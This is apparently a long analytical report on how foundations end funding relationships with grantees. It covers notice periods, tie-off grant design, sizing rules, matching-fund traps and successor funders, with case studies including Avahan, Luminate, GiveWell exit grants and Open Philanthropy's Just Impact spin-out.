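The survey therefore shows that some long-standing grantees get almost no warning, but not what share get less than a year's notice or by how much a typical funder overstates the notice it gives. Funders also have reason to check their own impressions, since one foundation employee told the researchers that grantees hold back honest feedback for fear of losing future money.

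The research on notice is also less independent than it looks, because much of the advice comes from people who worked with one foundation. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation commissioned the survey, published Norris's essay and employed Kibbe when her article appeared. It had good reason to study exits, since it was spending down its own money at the time.

### Larger surveys of single funders

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that surveys grantees on behalf of foundations, has asked former and soon-to-be former grantees of particular funders about those funders' exits. Each survey covers a single funder, which partly solves the problem of matching grantees' accounts with funders' accounts.

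The larger of two such surveys is the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The Kendeda Fund 2023 Grantee Perception Report* (2023). Kendeda, which supported causes including environmental and community work, planned to spend all its money by the end of 2023. Of the 225 grantees invited, 165 responded. On a seven-point scale, they gave the fund 6.56 for making clear that it would close and 6.28 for explaining the timeline. Their most common advice for other closing funders concerned advance notice, which came up in 31 of 121 suggestions. One grantee said that a lead time of about five years had been very helpful for planning, and another had used the time to build a cash reserve.

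Kendeda's grantees were in a fairly comfortable position. Some had known from their first grant that the fund would close, and the median grant covered only about 6 percent of a grantee's annual budget. Even so, a grantee can know that a funder will close without knowing when its own money will stop. One Kendeda grantee had learned of the closure years earlier but had not fully understood what it meant for its project.

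The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Luminate 2023 Exit Grantee Report* (2023) covers a harder case. Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group of philanthropies, had narrowed its strategy and was leaving some regions and subjects. Of 97 exiting grantees, 45 responded. They rated Luminate 5.80 out of seven for providing a clear timeline but only 3.73 for helping them plan how to sustain the work. Nearly four-fifths described their vulnerability after the exit as medium or high.

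A clear end date did not necessarily give these grantees enough time. "A year isn't that long in the world of raising money," one wrote. Another thought Luminate had settled everything too late to help with introductions to other funders. Luminate's exiting grantees were also much less comfortable approaching it with a problem than its other grantees had been (5.05 compared with 6.45). Funders may therefore have to ask grantees about problems during the notice period instead of waiting to hear about them.

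More recent surveys are broader but focus on the effects of government cuts. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *New CEP Study Reveals a Nonprofit Sector in Crisis* (2026) announced a nationally representative survey in which nonprofits worried about whether they could keep operating and asked funders for more support. Candid reports that in the center's 2025 data, more than 90 percent of foundation leaders thought their foundation was effective at understanding and responding to grantees' challenges, but nonprofits were less convinced. The questions were not about exits, but the difference resembles the one Behrens and Gordillo found.

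### Whether to tell grantees before the decision is final

Grantees whom Kibbe interviewed wanted to know early that a foundation might leave, even if it could tell them only that it was reviewing its priorities. Jennifer Oldham's blog post *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (2022), which has the same title as Kibbe's article, describes a foundation that gave this kind of early notice. The Healing Trust began rethinking its work in 2019 and told grantees that changes were coming before it had worked out the details.

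Early notice of a funder's exit can do harm, because employees may start looking for other jobs and other donors may lose confidence. *Heading for the Exit?* (Bissell, Jarvis and Christel, 2021) describes discussions in a group of funders that support government transparency. Some programme staff feared that one funder's exit would lead decision-makers at their own foundations to question the same work.

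A planned exit may not happen. At one of Kibbe's foundations, new leaders wanted to end an initiative after five years, but an outside evaluation persuaded them to continue it in a narrower form. If staff had told grantees as soon as the leaders proposed the exit, some might have laid people off unnecessarily. Another funder in her study told grantees very little until late in the exit, when more money was still possible. Those grantees were at a disadvantage when they finally had to prepare.

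Late notice leaves a grantee with fewer options. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that works on AI safety, has complained of late notice from Open Philanthropy. A warning that proves unnecessary usually does less harm than one that comes late, as long as the grantee responds in steps. While the funder decides, the grantee can delay a hire or send out a few extra funding applications, and it loses little if the grant is renewed. It can leave redundancies and programme closures until the decision is final. A grantee that hears nothing until three months before its grant ends cannot spread out its response in this way.

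A funder can reduce the harm from an early warning by saying when it will decide and how much money the grantee will receive whatever the decision. A director who knows that the board will vote in September and that the organisation has funding until the following December can plan for both outcomes. The director can also tell staff something much more reassuring than "our main funder may be leaving". The warning still does not count as notice, because the grantee does not yet know whether the money will end. The funder should give a definite answer as soon as it has one.

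Funders cannot count on keeping an exit quiet for long. Bridgespan (2016) estimates that moving from one programme area to another typically keeps a funder in the public eye for two to three years. Bissell and her co-authors recommend that funders tell grantees directly before any public announcement. When MacArthur left Mexico, its staff first met or called 80 organisations. They then followed a colleague's advice to "repeat, repeat, repeat", and asked other donors to mention the exit openly so that grantees would accept that it was happening.

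Other funders also like to hear early so they can plan for the needs an exit will create. But one Luminate grantee warned that explaining an exit can backfire, because other donors may treat the funder's reasons for leaving a field as reasons to avoid it. The grantee suggested that a departing funder be specific about its own circumstances and keep speaking up for the field.

### The harm done by "maybe"

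A vague answer can leave a grantee worse off than a refusal. Siegel Family Endowment's *You Spoke, We Listened* quotes one grantee that did not know whether the foundation was even considering a renewal and said, "I don't know where we stand." The grantee was unsure how much effort to put into the relationship and found it hard to concentrate on its programmes because of the uncertainty. Siegel acknowledged that grantees had raised a similar concern the year before and that the foundation was not improving as quickly as it wanted.

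Grantees can also lose time to find other money when a funder repeatedly hints at renewal. In Exponent Philanthropy's *Ghosting Grantees Isn’t a Strategy*, Victoria Marie Fernandez, who now works at a foundation, describes how her organisation lost a funder after five years, and with it 30 percent of its budget. Conversations had suggested that the support would continue. A few months later, two weeks before the foundation announced its annual call for proposals, the organisation learned that it would not be invited to apply. If the foundation had plainly said "we don't know" in those earlier conversations, the organisation would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

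Funders sometimes create false hope by trying to soften the news of an exit. An experienced grantmaker quoted by Candid warns against phrases such as "If it were up to me", which imply that someone else at the foundation might say yes. Staff changes can have the same effect. More than half of the nonprofits in the Johnson Center survey said the foundation's programme staff changed during the exit, and many described shifting messages and inconsistent direction.

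Moving the end date also causes confusion, even when it gives grantees more money. One Kendeda grantee was unsure how long the fund would take to close and wondered whether the changing timetable made a renewal possible. An extension is still worth having, but the funder should state the new end date and say whether another extension is possible.

Sometimes a funder is uncertain because its board really has not decided. It can then say what the decision depends on and when it will come, and tell the grantee to plan for a no. If the money arrives, the grantee will have made some unnecessary applications, and perhaps found a second funder.

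## Tie-off grants: how large, how long and on what terms

A grantee with a year's notice still has to pay its staff while it looks for new donors or plans cuts. Many funders therefore make a tie-off grant, a final grant meant to help the grantee adjust. Open Philanthropy calls this an exit grant.

Some funders Kibbe interviewed only hoped that a tie-off grant would give the grantee time to find other money, while others attached specific goals. The MacArthur Foundation says its extra support may allow time for fundraising or "address a final, important issue". A funder can reasonably restrict a grant for finishing a report to that work. But a grantee looking for new donors still has to meet all its usual costs, so it needs money it can spend on any of them.

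### Forms of final grant

The simplest tie-off grant is one more grant of about the usual size. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, makes a last grant that covers a year or more and has as few restrictions as possible. The grantee can use it to wind the work down gracefully or to improve the chances that someone else will fund it. Such a grant looks just like a renewal, so a grantee may carry on as before and then lose all the money at once a year later. Hewlett's staff try to prevent this by stating plainly that the grant is the last one, "even at the risk of sounding undiplomatic", and then confirming it in a letter that the grantee can share with others and use for planning.

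The Hewlett official who describes this practice thinks that telling grantees a grant is final can help them. They have to decide whether the work is central to their mission, and the official has often seen them become more entrepreneurial. That may be true of many grantees, but funders probably hear less from the ones that closed.

A step-down spreads the loss over several years, so the grantee avoids what Kibbe calls a fiscal cliff. The early first cut also gives the grantee a reason to start adjusting at once. But the funder usually sets the schedule before anyone knows how quickly new money will arrive, so the next cut comes even if a large grant application fails. In the survey by Behrens and Gordillo, half of the foundations that made multi-year final grants used a step-down, but three of the four foundations interviewed kept their final grants level.

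A funder can also pay everything at once. Norris describes several grantmakers that gave about 18 months of general operating support at the previous funding level, usually paid in full when the grantee signed the agreement. The grantee can then decide when to spend the money and doesn't have to worry about later payments. But a board that dislikes layoffs may spend the whole sum on postponing them. A large bank balance can also make other donors think the organisation doesn't need their help.

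Bridgespan's *Saying Goodbye* suggests a loan to cover the gap between old and new funding. This works if a new funder has promised money that will arrive after the old grant ends. Without such a promise, the loan is risky because new donors who only replace the old grant leave no money for repayment.

Some funders spend their last grant on something lasting, such as a building or an endowment. Norris warns against ending with a contribution to a building. Permits and fundraising campaigns run late, and the new building may cost more to run than the grantee expected. Norris makes an exception for an endowment, which the grantee invests so that it can spend the returns. An endowment never has to run out, but at a payout of 5 percent a year, replacing a grant of $100,000 a year takes $2 million, or twenty years of grants at once. An endowment the size of an ordinary tie-off grant would permanently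 replace only a small part of the lost income.

MacArthur made time-limited "capstone" investments in some grantees. In Mexico, it narrowed its work to a last push to give midwifery a prominent place in the national healthcare strategy, according to Inside Philanthropy. A final push like this suits a goal that is close, but it can fail if the decision depends on a government that is slow to act.

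Some grantees will not survive on their own, and the most useful grant for them may be one that pays for closing or merging. Closing costs include severance, the rest of the lease and staff time to finish the work or hand it over. The grantees Kibbe interviewed also recommended asking the funder for money to preserve and share what earlier grants had produced. In a merger, two organisations have to pay for legal work and may run duplicate systems for several months. Both kinds of grant are hard to time. A director who asks for closure money while still applying to other donors risks signalling to them that the organisation is finished, but if the director waits, the departing funder may have left. A flexible grant avoids this problem because the grantee can spend it on fundraising first and switch to closing or merging later.

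### A worked example

A hypothetical charity spends $2 million a year and gets $1.2 million of it (60 percent) from one funder. After the funder leaves, donations from new donors rise linearly from zero, reaching a rate of $600,000 a year after 12 months and replacing the full $1.2 million a year after 24.

If the funder stops paying on the day it announces the exit, the charity raises $300,000 in the first year and $900,000 in the second. It needs $2.4 million over those two years, so it falls short by $1.2 million, with three-quarters of the shortfall in the first year.

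Suppose instead that the funder pays for another 12 months after giving notice. The charity still raises $300,000 from new donors in the first year, but doesn't need it until the second, when it is $300,000 short. If it has been able to save the money it raised early, those savings cover the shortfall.

The extra year of funding costs the funder $1.2 million, exactly the size of the gap. A lump sum of $1.2 million would work equally well, as would a step-down of $900,000 and then $300,000. With the step-down, the charity doesn't have to save anything, because each payment matches that year's forecast shortfall. However, the payments will match the actual shortfalls only if the forecast is right.

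Suppose instead that the charity can replace only half the money, again in a straight line over 24 months. Its new income levels off at $600,000 a year, so it can sustain a budget of $1.4 million. The table shows how far its income falls short of $2 million in each case.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity replaces all the money, no further funding | $900,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
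| Same, with 12 months' funding but no saving | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Same, with 12 months' funding and saving | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Charity replaces half the money, no further funding | $1,050,000 | $750,000 | $600,000 |
| Same, with 12 months' funding and saving | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The tie-off grant lets the charity shrink in an orderly way, though it can't preserve the charity in its old form. Without the grant, the charity can spend only $950,000 in the first year and $1.25 million in the second. It has to shrink to less than half its size and then rebuild to $1.4 million, probably after losing people it would have wanted to keep. With the grant, it can spend $2 million in the first year and $1.4 million in the second. The director has a year to decide which programmes to close and has to make cuts only once.

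Assuming a straight line is also optimistic, because foundations decide slowly. If the charity raises nothing in the first year and then replaces all the money steadily during the second, the gap grows from $1.2 million to $1.8 million, or 18 months of the old funding, the same length as in Norris's pattern.

A charity of the same size that gets only 10 percent of its budget from the departing funder loses $200,000 a year. With straight-line replacement and no further funding, it is short by $150,000 in the first year and $50,000 in the second. It could probably cover that by leaving a post or two empty. If it never replaces more than half of the lost money, its budget will be 5 percent smaller. Another year of funding would still help, but clear notice might be enough.

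### Restrictions that defeat the purpose

In the example, the charity survives the second year intact only because it can save $300,000 in the first. Many grant agreements make this difficult by requiring the grantee to spend the money within the grant period and return the rest. The charity can get round this by spending the departing funder's money first and saving what the new donors give, but only if the new donors allow it. Often they will want to pay for a new project, which brings new costs and does little to fill the gap.

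Restricting how a tie-off grant is spent can do as much damage. A project grant usually can't pay for severance or for the director's time on fundraising. It may also commit staff to new work in the months when they need to reorganise.

Even restrictions meant to help the grantee can fail. Norris found that final grants for new fundraising staff, offered as a kind of compensation for the lost support, failed fairly often. One funder Kibbe cites paid for fundraising consultants to help organisations that the foundation had largely created, and did not think any of the organisations had benefited. The consultants blamed the organisations' unwillingness to do what was needed. The funders Kibbe cites advise against making a last-minute fundraising grant by default, because it will almost certainly be "too little, too late". A grantee that wants a fundraiser can use flexible money to hire one.

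Sometimes a grantee cannot spend its money on time for reasons it doesn't control. *SCI Foundation — Support for Deworming and Worm Burden Mapping (January 2022)* (2022), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a $20.2 million grant to a charity that helps governments treat children for parasitic worms. In June 2024, about $8.6 million was still unspent because treatment campaigns and surveys had run late, the authorities had suspended public health activities in Sudan, and another funder had shared the costs in Madagascar. GiveWell recommended extending the grant by a year. Only a small part of the grant was exit funding, but a strict deadline on the whole grant would have taken away more than two-fifths of the money.

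### Why flexible money is useful and hard to replace

Funders and grantees in Behrens and Gordillo's survey both said that losing general operating support was especially hard on grantees, and several foundations called it the hardest funding to replace. Few donors offer it, and it pays for things like rent and accounting that are hard to pitch as an attractive project. This also makes it very useful as a final grant. Staff at one foundation said they might switch a grantee from project funding to general support for its last grant.

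This switch can backfire if the grantee uses the money to take on permanent costs. A group that used to pay its finance manager from several sources may put the whole salary on the final grant, then have no funding for it when the grant ends. One nonprofit told the researchers that general support had been valuable at the time but had not made the organisation stronger, and was very hard to replace. A flexible final grant is safer when the grantee spends it on costs that will end, such as severance, six months of a consultant's time or the salaries of staff in a programme that is closing. Only four nonprofits in the survey had received a flexible final grant, too few to show how often grantees get this wrong.

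The Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey of 45 grantees that Luminate was leaving provides better evidence. Luminate's funding was unusually flexible, with 79 percent of the grantees saying their money was unrestricted, compared with 22 percent at the median funder in the center's data. Nearly three-quarters had grants of two years or longer. On average, they gave Luminate 5.05 out of seven for providing exit funding in a way that let them continue their work successfully. That is a decent score, but only 30 percent expected to continue the work in the same form.

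Luminate did not treat all these grantees alike. It gave 32 of them help beyond the grant, and these also tended to have larger and more flexible grants:

| | Received other help | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grantees | 32 | 13 |
| Median grant | $404,000 | $200,000 |
| Unrestricted | 93% | 42% |
| Rating of exit funding, out of seven | 5.38 | 4.17 |
| Medium or high vulnerability after the exit | 87% | 50% |

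The better-funded group was happier with the exit funding even though more of its members felt vulnerable. This suggests that larger and more flexible grants help. However, the groups are small, and the other help the better-funded group received may also have raised its ratings.

*Learning to leave well* (May, Winslow and Martens) reviewed 15 exits from education work by Porticus, a philanthropic organisation that had narrowed its strategy. Staff and grantees had expected programmes to last about ten years, but Porticus ended them after the first phase. It honoured its existing grants and offered every closing programme additional flexible grants over several years. Most grantees used the money to adapt their existing work, for example so that others could use their teaching materials, rather than to start something new.

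The people interviewed thought that the extra grants, long lead times and flexibility made the results much more likely to last. They were less hopeful about changes to national policy, which would have needed a longer investment. Porticus commissioned the review. It ended in early 2025, so it mostly records what people expected to happen. Its evidence is still useful because it comes from exits that surprised the grantees, who need more help from a final grant than they would in a planned ending.

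### Designing the grant with the grantee

A funder that offers flexible money still has to agree with the grantee on what the money is for. Mannix and Lamb (2021), in *How to responsibly end funding relationships with charities*, recommend setting the objective together and then letting the grantee choose how to reach it. They wrote it for NPC, a British consultancy for charities and funders, after working with the Stone Family Foundation. The funder should state the budget and the period at the start, and let the grantee change its plans later.

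Before deciding the size, length and terms of an exit grant, the funder should ask how losing the money would affect the organisation and what other problems it faces. Some grantees are well placed to manage without an exit grant. Others may need an extension of the existing grant while they look for another way to pay for the work, or money to improve their fundraising, marketing or measurement of results.

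Grantees are likely to agree with whatever the funder seems to prefer. If a programme officer mentions fundraising, the grantee may propose a fundraising post even when paying for a merger would be better for it. Mannix and Lamb therefore advise funders to let the grantee lead and to act as a sounding board, asking why it chose its proposal and rejected the alternatives. These questions can easily feel like an exam when the person asking also controls the money. It would help to tell the grantee that the amount is settled and that an honest answer can't reduce it.

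The grantee also needs time to consult its staff and board and revise the proposal, so the work has to start well before the existing grant ends. Norris similarly found that planning went best during the last stage of the second-to-last grant.

Once the grant begins, the funder can ask the grantee for less work. Norris suggests accepting the grantee's annual report with a short cover letter instead of a custom report. This gives the grantee more time for other donors and makes it clear that the relationship has changed.

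### How large the grant should be

One of Kibbe's funders said there was no formula for ending a grant, only "a standard for what seems fair or reasonable". Several funders have still used simple rules. GiveWell has sized exit grants in quite different ways and published its reasoning for them.

GiveWell's *UC Berkeley — Research Support Exit Grant* (2020) bases the amount on past funding. GiveWell had recommended $170,000 to pay for a research assistant for two years and did not plan to renew the grant. It then recommended a further $88,000, half the original grant plus a small cost-of-living adjustment. In general, GiveWell makes exit grants to keep programmes going long enough to find other money, protect staff and beneficiaries from a sudden shutdown, and maintain its own reputation as a responsible funder.

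A rule based on past funding is easy to apply, and both sides already know the figure. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a given number of months' funding covers a replacement period twice as long. One year of funding, Hewlett's minimum, is enough for a grantee that needs two years to replace the money, and Norris's 18 months would cover three years. But the rule gives the same number of months to a grantee that could manage without them as to one that could not.

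When GiveWell announced in 2021 that it would stop listing nine "standout charities", it recommended that Open Philanthropy give each of them a flat exit grant of $100,000 (GiveWell 2021). GiveWell considered these charities strong but was less confident about them than about its top charities. A reader objected that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures had usually given each charity that much every year. The charities were also losing the donations that came through GiveWell, which the reader thought were an important source of income for at least one of them, the Iodine Global Network.

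GiveWell replied that it had discussed the timing with the charities, wanted their donors to start giving to them directly as soon as possible, and had sent past donors instructions for doing so. This could well have kept some of the donations coming, but it does not resolve the objection about size. If the reader was right, the exit grant replaced one year of the regular grant and none of the donations. A flat amount is simple and treats all charities alike, but it does not reflect how much each one stands to lose.

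By 2023, GiveWell typically aimed to provide at least two years of funding when it left a programme, because grantees had told it that this was a reasonable time for planning. GiveWell (2023) describes a $1.5 million grant to Unlimit Health (formerly the SCI Foundation) for deworming in Burundi and Mauritania. GiveWell calculated the amount by subtracting about $300,000 that the charity already had from the programmes' budgets, which totalled about $1.8 million over two years.

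GiveWell normally subtracts a grantee's savings from any grant it makes, which leaves more money for other good causes. When a funder is leaving, this can penalize a grantee for saving. If new donors did the same to the charity in the worked example, they would give $300,000 less because it had saved $300,000, and the gap would return. A departing funder could avoid discouraging saving by ignoring reserves below a certain level, such as six months of costs.

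GiveWell's staff thought Unlimit Health had only a 20 percent chance of raising outside money to continue both programmes in line with international guidelines, and only about $40,000 of the budget was for finding domestic funding. The main case for the grant was therefore the treatment it would pay for and the time it gave the charity and the governments to plan. That may have been enough to justify the grant, because GiveWell's older estimates had put the programmes well above its usual standard of cost-effectiveness. GiveWell was leaving mostly because keeping those estimates up to date took too much research time for such small programmes.

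In its 2022 grant, GiveWell included $0.9 million for one last year of deworming in Uganda, Niger and Zanzibar, a length it called a "rough guess". It estimated that this work did about as much good per dollar as giving people cash, or less. At the time, it typically funded programmes that it rated at least eight times as good as cash. By its own estimates, then, the exit funding did at most about an eighth of the good that the money could have done elsewhere. Those estimates leave out the harm that a sudden stop would have caused, which the grant was meant to prevent.

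A funder could instead give the most where the grant would most improve a grantee's chance of survival. Suppose a $300,000 grant would raise one group's chance from 90 to 95 percent, a second group's from 40 to 80 percent and a third group's from 5 to 10 percent. Under this approach, the second group should get the grant. A funder that considered only dependence might choose the third group, because that group might rely on it most. But nobody can estimate these chances accurately, and every grantee has a reason to describe itself as fragile but worth saving. The third group may also have the strongest claim on the funder, if it was created at the funder's request.

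Past funding is a sensible starting point for sizing a tie-off grant because neither side can easily dispute it. The funder can then add months for grantees that depend on it heavily or work in fields with few other donors, and offer less to those that would lose only a small share of their budget. If a charity will probably close anyway, another full year of programmes may do little, and a smaller grant could instead pay for severance and a proper handover.

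## Finding successor funders and preparing grantees to manage without the money

A tie-off grant only postpones the loss of a funder's money. The grantee needs other donors to avoid making cuts when the grant runs out, and the departing funder often knows who is likely to give. It can help with anything from an hour of a programme officer's time to tens of millions of dollars.

### References, introductions and early warnings

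The cheapest help is a letter or public statement saying that the exit is not a judgement on the grantee's work. Donors learn little from praise that a foundation gives to everyone it drops, so the statement should describe what the grantee achieved. The funder's reason for leaving can still put other donors off, as one Luminate grantee warned. When Open Philanthropy gave up its criminal justice programme, Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, praised the programme's staff and called the cause "broadly underfunded", but also wrote that global aid charities were more cost-effective. Donors committed to reducing imprisonment in America could ignore that comparison, but it might lead those who rank causes by cost-effectiveness, as many AI safety donors do, to leave as well.

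A personal introduction lets another donor ask questions. It works if that donor likes the same kind of work and has money to spare. If the departing funder was the only one that valued, say, slow theoretical research, introductions may only use up the director's time. If the new donor has a fixed budget, funding the grantee may leave less for another organisation. Norris also warns that a funder must be able to explain its choices to grantees who ask for an introduction and are refused. To do that, the funder could offer an introduction whenever a grantee fits the other donor's published criteria.

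Telling the grantee's other funders early gives them time to adjust their budgets. A co-funder told in September may be able to add money for the following year, but if it isn't told until January, it may have to wait twelve months. In the article by Bissell and her co-authors, which Giving Compass republished in part, funders found discussions of exits "much more real" when they had grantees in common. Early warning doesn't help much if the co-funders are leaving too, perhaps because of the same market crash, but the funders can still agree to stagger their last payments so that the grantee doesn't lose all of their support in the same month.

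### Meetings, matching grants and pooled funds

A departing funder can also bring several possible successors together and show them every affected grant, with its size and end date. But each may wait for the others to pay. Suppose a research group needs $600,000, and three funders would each give $200,000 if the other two did, but none wants to go first. The departing funder can ask each one privately what it would give on that condition, and announce the commitments once they total $600,000. This problem doesn't arise when a single funder takes over, as the Navigation Fund did with some of the animal-welfare grants that Good Ventures ended in 2024. Bringing funders together won't help if none of them likes the work.

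With a matching grant, the departing funder gives a dollar for every dollar that new donors give, up to a limit. This gives donors a reason to act before a deadline, but a grantee that finds no new donors gets nothing from the departing funder. The funder can avoid this by making only part of the money conditional. With a $400,000 tie-off grant, it might pay $200,000 outright and offer the other $200,000 as a match. The grantee would then have $200,000 if it raised nothing and $600,000 if it raised $200,000.

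In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and the fund's staff choose the grants. This suits donors who care about a field but have no experts of their own, though they have to agree on the fund's aims and accept its staff's decisions. If the departing funder supplies $8 million of a $10 million pool, grantees will still lose most of their funding when it leaves.

The most expensive method is to spin a programme out, which means turning its staff into an independent grantmaker with several years of funding. The people who know the grantees stay in place, and they can raise money from donors who would never have given to their old employer. The new grantmaker needs a leader whom other donors trust. If those donors don't give, all the grantees face another exit when the seed money runs out.

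### The matching-fund trap

Matching arrangements can make an exit much more damaging than the departing funder expects. Suppose a charity has a budget of $1 million. Foundation A gives $300,000, Foundation B matches A's grant dollar for dollar, and other donors give $400,000. If A leaves, B's match ends too, and the charity loses $600,000, twice A's grant.

A step-down can be even more awkward if B instead gives a fixed $300,000 on condition that A gives at least $250,000. The table shows how much the charity gets from the two foundations together.

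| A's grant | Total if B matches each dollar | Total if B requires at least $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the fixed condition, A's first cut of $100,000 costs the charity $400,000. A would do better to pay $300,000 for one more year and then stop than to pay $200,000 one year and $100,000 the next. Both options cost A $300,000, but the single payment brings in another $300,000 from B.

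A can find out about the trap by asking the charity which other money depends on A's grant. Bissell and her co-authors suggest that funders requiring a match, such as B, consider a grace period after a partner leaves. B would give no more than it had already planned, and the charity would lose only $300,000 while it looked for a replacement for A. B could also agree to match money from any new donor, so that the charity would need to raise $300,000 instead of $600,000 to recover.

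### Building capacity before the exit

Some grantees will not find a successor funder and will need to raise smaller sums from more people or manage with less. Funders can help by paying for fundraising staff, financial planning, a reserve or advice on mergers. Hardly any of the nonprofits in the Johnson Center survey had received such help.

Most preparation for a funder's exit takes years to have much effect. A charity that saves 5 percent of its budget each year will after five years have enough to run for three months, but if it starts only a year before the funder leaves, it will have enough for less than three weeks. A new fundraiser also takes time to bring in money, and cannot do much without a clear strategy to present to donors. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, La Piana notes that grantees often blame their boards for not raising money, when the underlying problem may be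 an unclear strategy or a board that lacks confidence in the managers.

The Beldon Fund, a foundation that spent all its money and closed, tried to help its grantees find other income. It gave them three days of intensive training, followed by national and regional sessions, and paid some of them to carry out their fundraising plans. La Piana reports that by the end only a few had replaced the lost money, though most had increased their income from individual donors and other sources. The increase might have been enough to keep some of them open at a smaller size.

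The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation started much earlier. In 2008 it decided to spend most of its assets by 2016, and it planned to keep helping nonprofits strengthen themselves until 2020. Soon after the decision, according to Norris, it developed a tool for assessing how well a grantee could withstand a shock. It also hired a director of organisational effectiveness, who helped programme staff find and fix grantees' weaknesses while ordinary grants were still running. As the end approached, a support team advised on final grants and sometimes took them over, so grantees had someone to talk to when their programme officer left.

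This allowed the foundation to treat a weak board or poor accounts as an ordinary management problem, years before it became an emergency. Norris does not compare the foundation's grantees with similar organisations that got no such help, so it is hard to say how many more grantees survived as a result.

Starting early does not guarantee that grantees will manage without the money. The AVI CHAI Foundation began a 15-year spend-down in 2005 and started building grantees' capacity in 2009. It found that this work needed different skills from ordinary grantmaking and took more staff time, and that with small or vulnerable organisations, patience was "sometimes rewarded with failure". Grantees also do not always want training. "Grantees do not need another workshop or training," one programme director told Bissell and her co-authors, who recommend help tailored to each organisation.

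La Piana suggests controlling the cost by giving every grantee a basic level of support, such as two years of transition funding, and offering workshops to a smaller group. A few could then get their own consultant to rework their finances or negotiate a merger. Sometimes only part of an organisation can move to another one. When EJUSA, an American criminal justice nonprofit, closed, it transferred its Restorative Justice Project to the Center for Justice Innovation. Several staff members went with the project, as did money to restart it. An adviser who knows the field can help a director spot the chance for a transfer like this while there is still money to send with it.

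### Avahan: from the Gates Foundation to the Indian government

In 2003 the Gates Foundation started Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India. It paid for about 200 local programmes serving roughly 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs. Outreach workers called peer educators gave advice and distributed condoms, and clinics treated sexually transmitted infections. The foundation and the Indian government agreed in 2006 that the government would eventually take over, and in 2009 they set a timetable. Mostly the same local organisations would run the programmes, but with government contracts and funding.

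Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, followed the transfer as it happened, and knew of no other evaluation that had done this. They surveyed the managers of 80 local programmes just before the handover and 70 of those programmes again about a year after it. They also studied 15 programmes in depth through 83 interviews and 45 focus groups. The transfer took place in three rounds:

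| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programmes transferred | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Preparation began | 1–3 months before | 6 months before on average | 9 months before on average |
| Reserve stocks of supplies | None planned | In two states | For all programmes |
| Managers who said it went smoothly | No survey | 79% | 93% |

The 2009 round went badly. Government contracts often arrived months late, leaving programmes short of cash and condoms, and some peer educators did not know a transfer was taking place. In one state, officials told the organisation that had overseen the programmes to stop helping them. *Management practices to support donor transition* (Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) quotes an official who admitted that everyone had thought "the programme could just be taken over".

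For the later rounds, the foundation and its partners appointed transition managers, budgeted for the handover and agreed in advance that the old overseers could continue to help. Because the government paid less than Avahan had, many programmes had to cut salaries, travel and training before the transfer, and some laid off staff. A successor funder may want the work but refuse to pay as much for it, so a generous funder can make its grantees harder to hand over.

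Six months after the transfer, peer educators were still reaching a similar share of people and distributing a similar number of condoms. After about a year, roughly 70 percent of managers said their programme had changed significantly. They liked many of the changes, including closer supervision, but 63 percent had smaller budgets and about 30 percent had run out of condoms or medicines. The people using the services were less satisfied. They missed the general health care that Avahan had provided, and the loss of small sums for tea and refreshments damaged morale far out of proportion to the amounts. The Gates Foundation responded with another year of support, then three years of limited help for community groups.

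The evaluation had no comparison group, and relations between the two sides had also improved, so it cannot show that better preparation caused the smoother rounds. One of the evaluators worked for the government department that was taking over, and the managers depended on the government for their contracts. The managers don't seem to have held back much criticism, though, since none of those whose payment timing had changed said it had improved.

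Few grantees have such a capable successor funder. By 2009 the government had about 1,200 similar programmes of its own. Its national AIDS plan had a budget of $2.5 billion, including roughly $550 million for prevention among high-risk groups.

Even so, the new funder soon became unreliable. *Sex Worker Community-led Interventions Interrupt Sexually Transmitted Infection/Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* reports that Ashodaya, a sex-worker organisation that had been part of Avahan, lost its government funding from May 2014 to February 2015. Outreach, condom distribution and routine checkups fell sharply, and symptomatic sexually transmitted infections then surged. Services recovered after the organisation lobbied policymakers, but fell again during another funding interruption in 2016.

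Other programmes had similar trouble. The government cut the central AIDS budget for 2015–16 by 22 percent and asked the states to make up the difference, and thousands of workers went unpaid for months, according to Trade Arabia's *India AIDS fight hit by funding crisis*. The government later restored the budget, but Kuchroo (2016), in *Aid cut hits AIDS fight*, found health workers still waiting for the money. The surveys had ended by then. A departing funder could keep a small emergency fund for such gaps and check on its former grantees for longer than a year.

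### Just Impact: Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme

Open Philanthropy had given more than $130 million to criminal justice reform over six years when it spun the programme out in November 2021. The programme's leaders, Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, moved to a new organisation, Just Impact, which makes grants and advises other donors. Robinson and Berger announced about $50 million in seed funding over three and a half years, which Open Philanthropy's grant page later put at $52 million. This came to about $15 million a year, down from an average of about $22 million.

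The plan was for other donors to make up the difference and eventually add more. Open Philanthropy said it might continue its support after the seed grant, depending on Just Impact's results and on what else it could do with the money. It also called the spin-out an experiment and said that, if it went well, it might regularly start programmes and then spin them out.

Just Impact works partly through an advocacy organisation that dates from 2017. ProPublica's *Accountable Justice Action Fund* gives that organisation's finances after the spin-out:

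| | Year to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 | Year to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $19.9M | $11.5M | $2.1M |
| Total spending | $8.5M | $7.4M | $6.9M |
| Net assets at end of year | $16.5M | $21.2M | $17.4M |

The organisation's income had always been uneven, which makes the fall in contributions less alarming. It received $17 million in 2018 and only $200,000 in 2019. In August 2024 it had enough money to keep spending at the same rate for about two and a half years, well past the end of the seed grant in 2025. The contributions also include some of Open Philanthropy's own money. Cause IQ's *Just Impact Advisors* lists a $6.25 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate.

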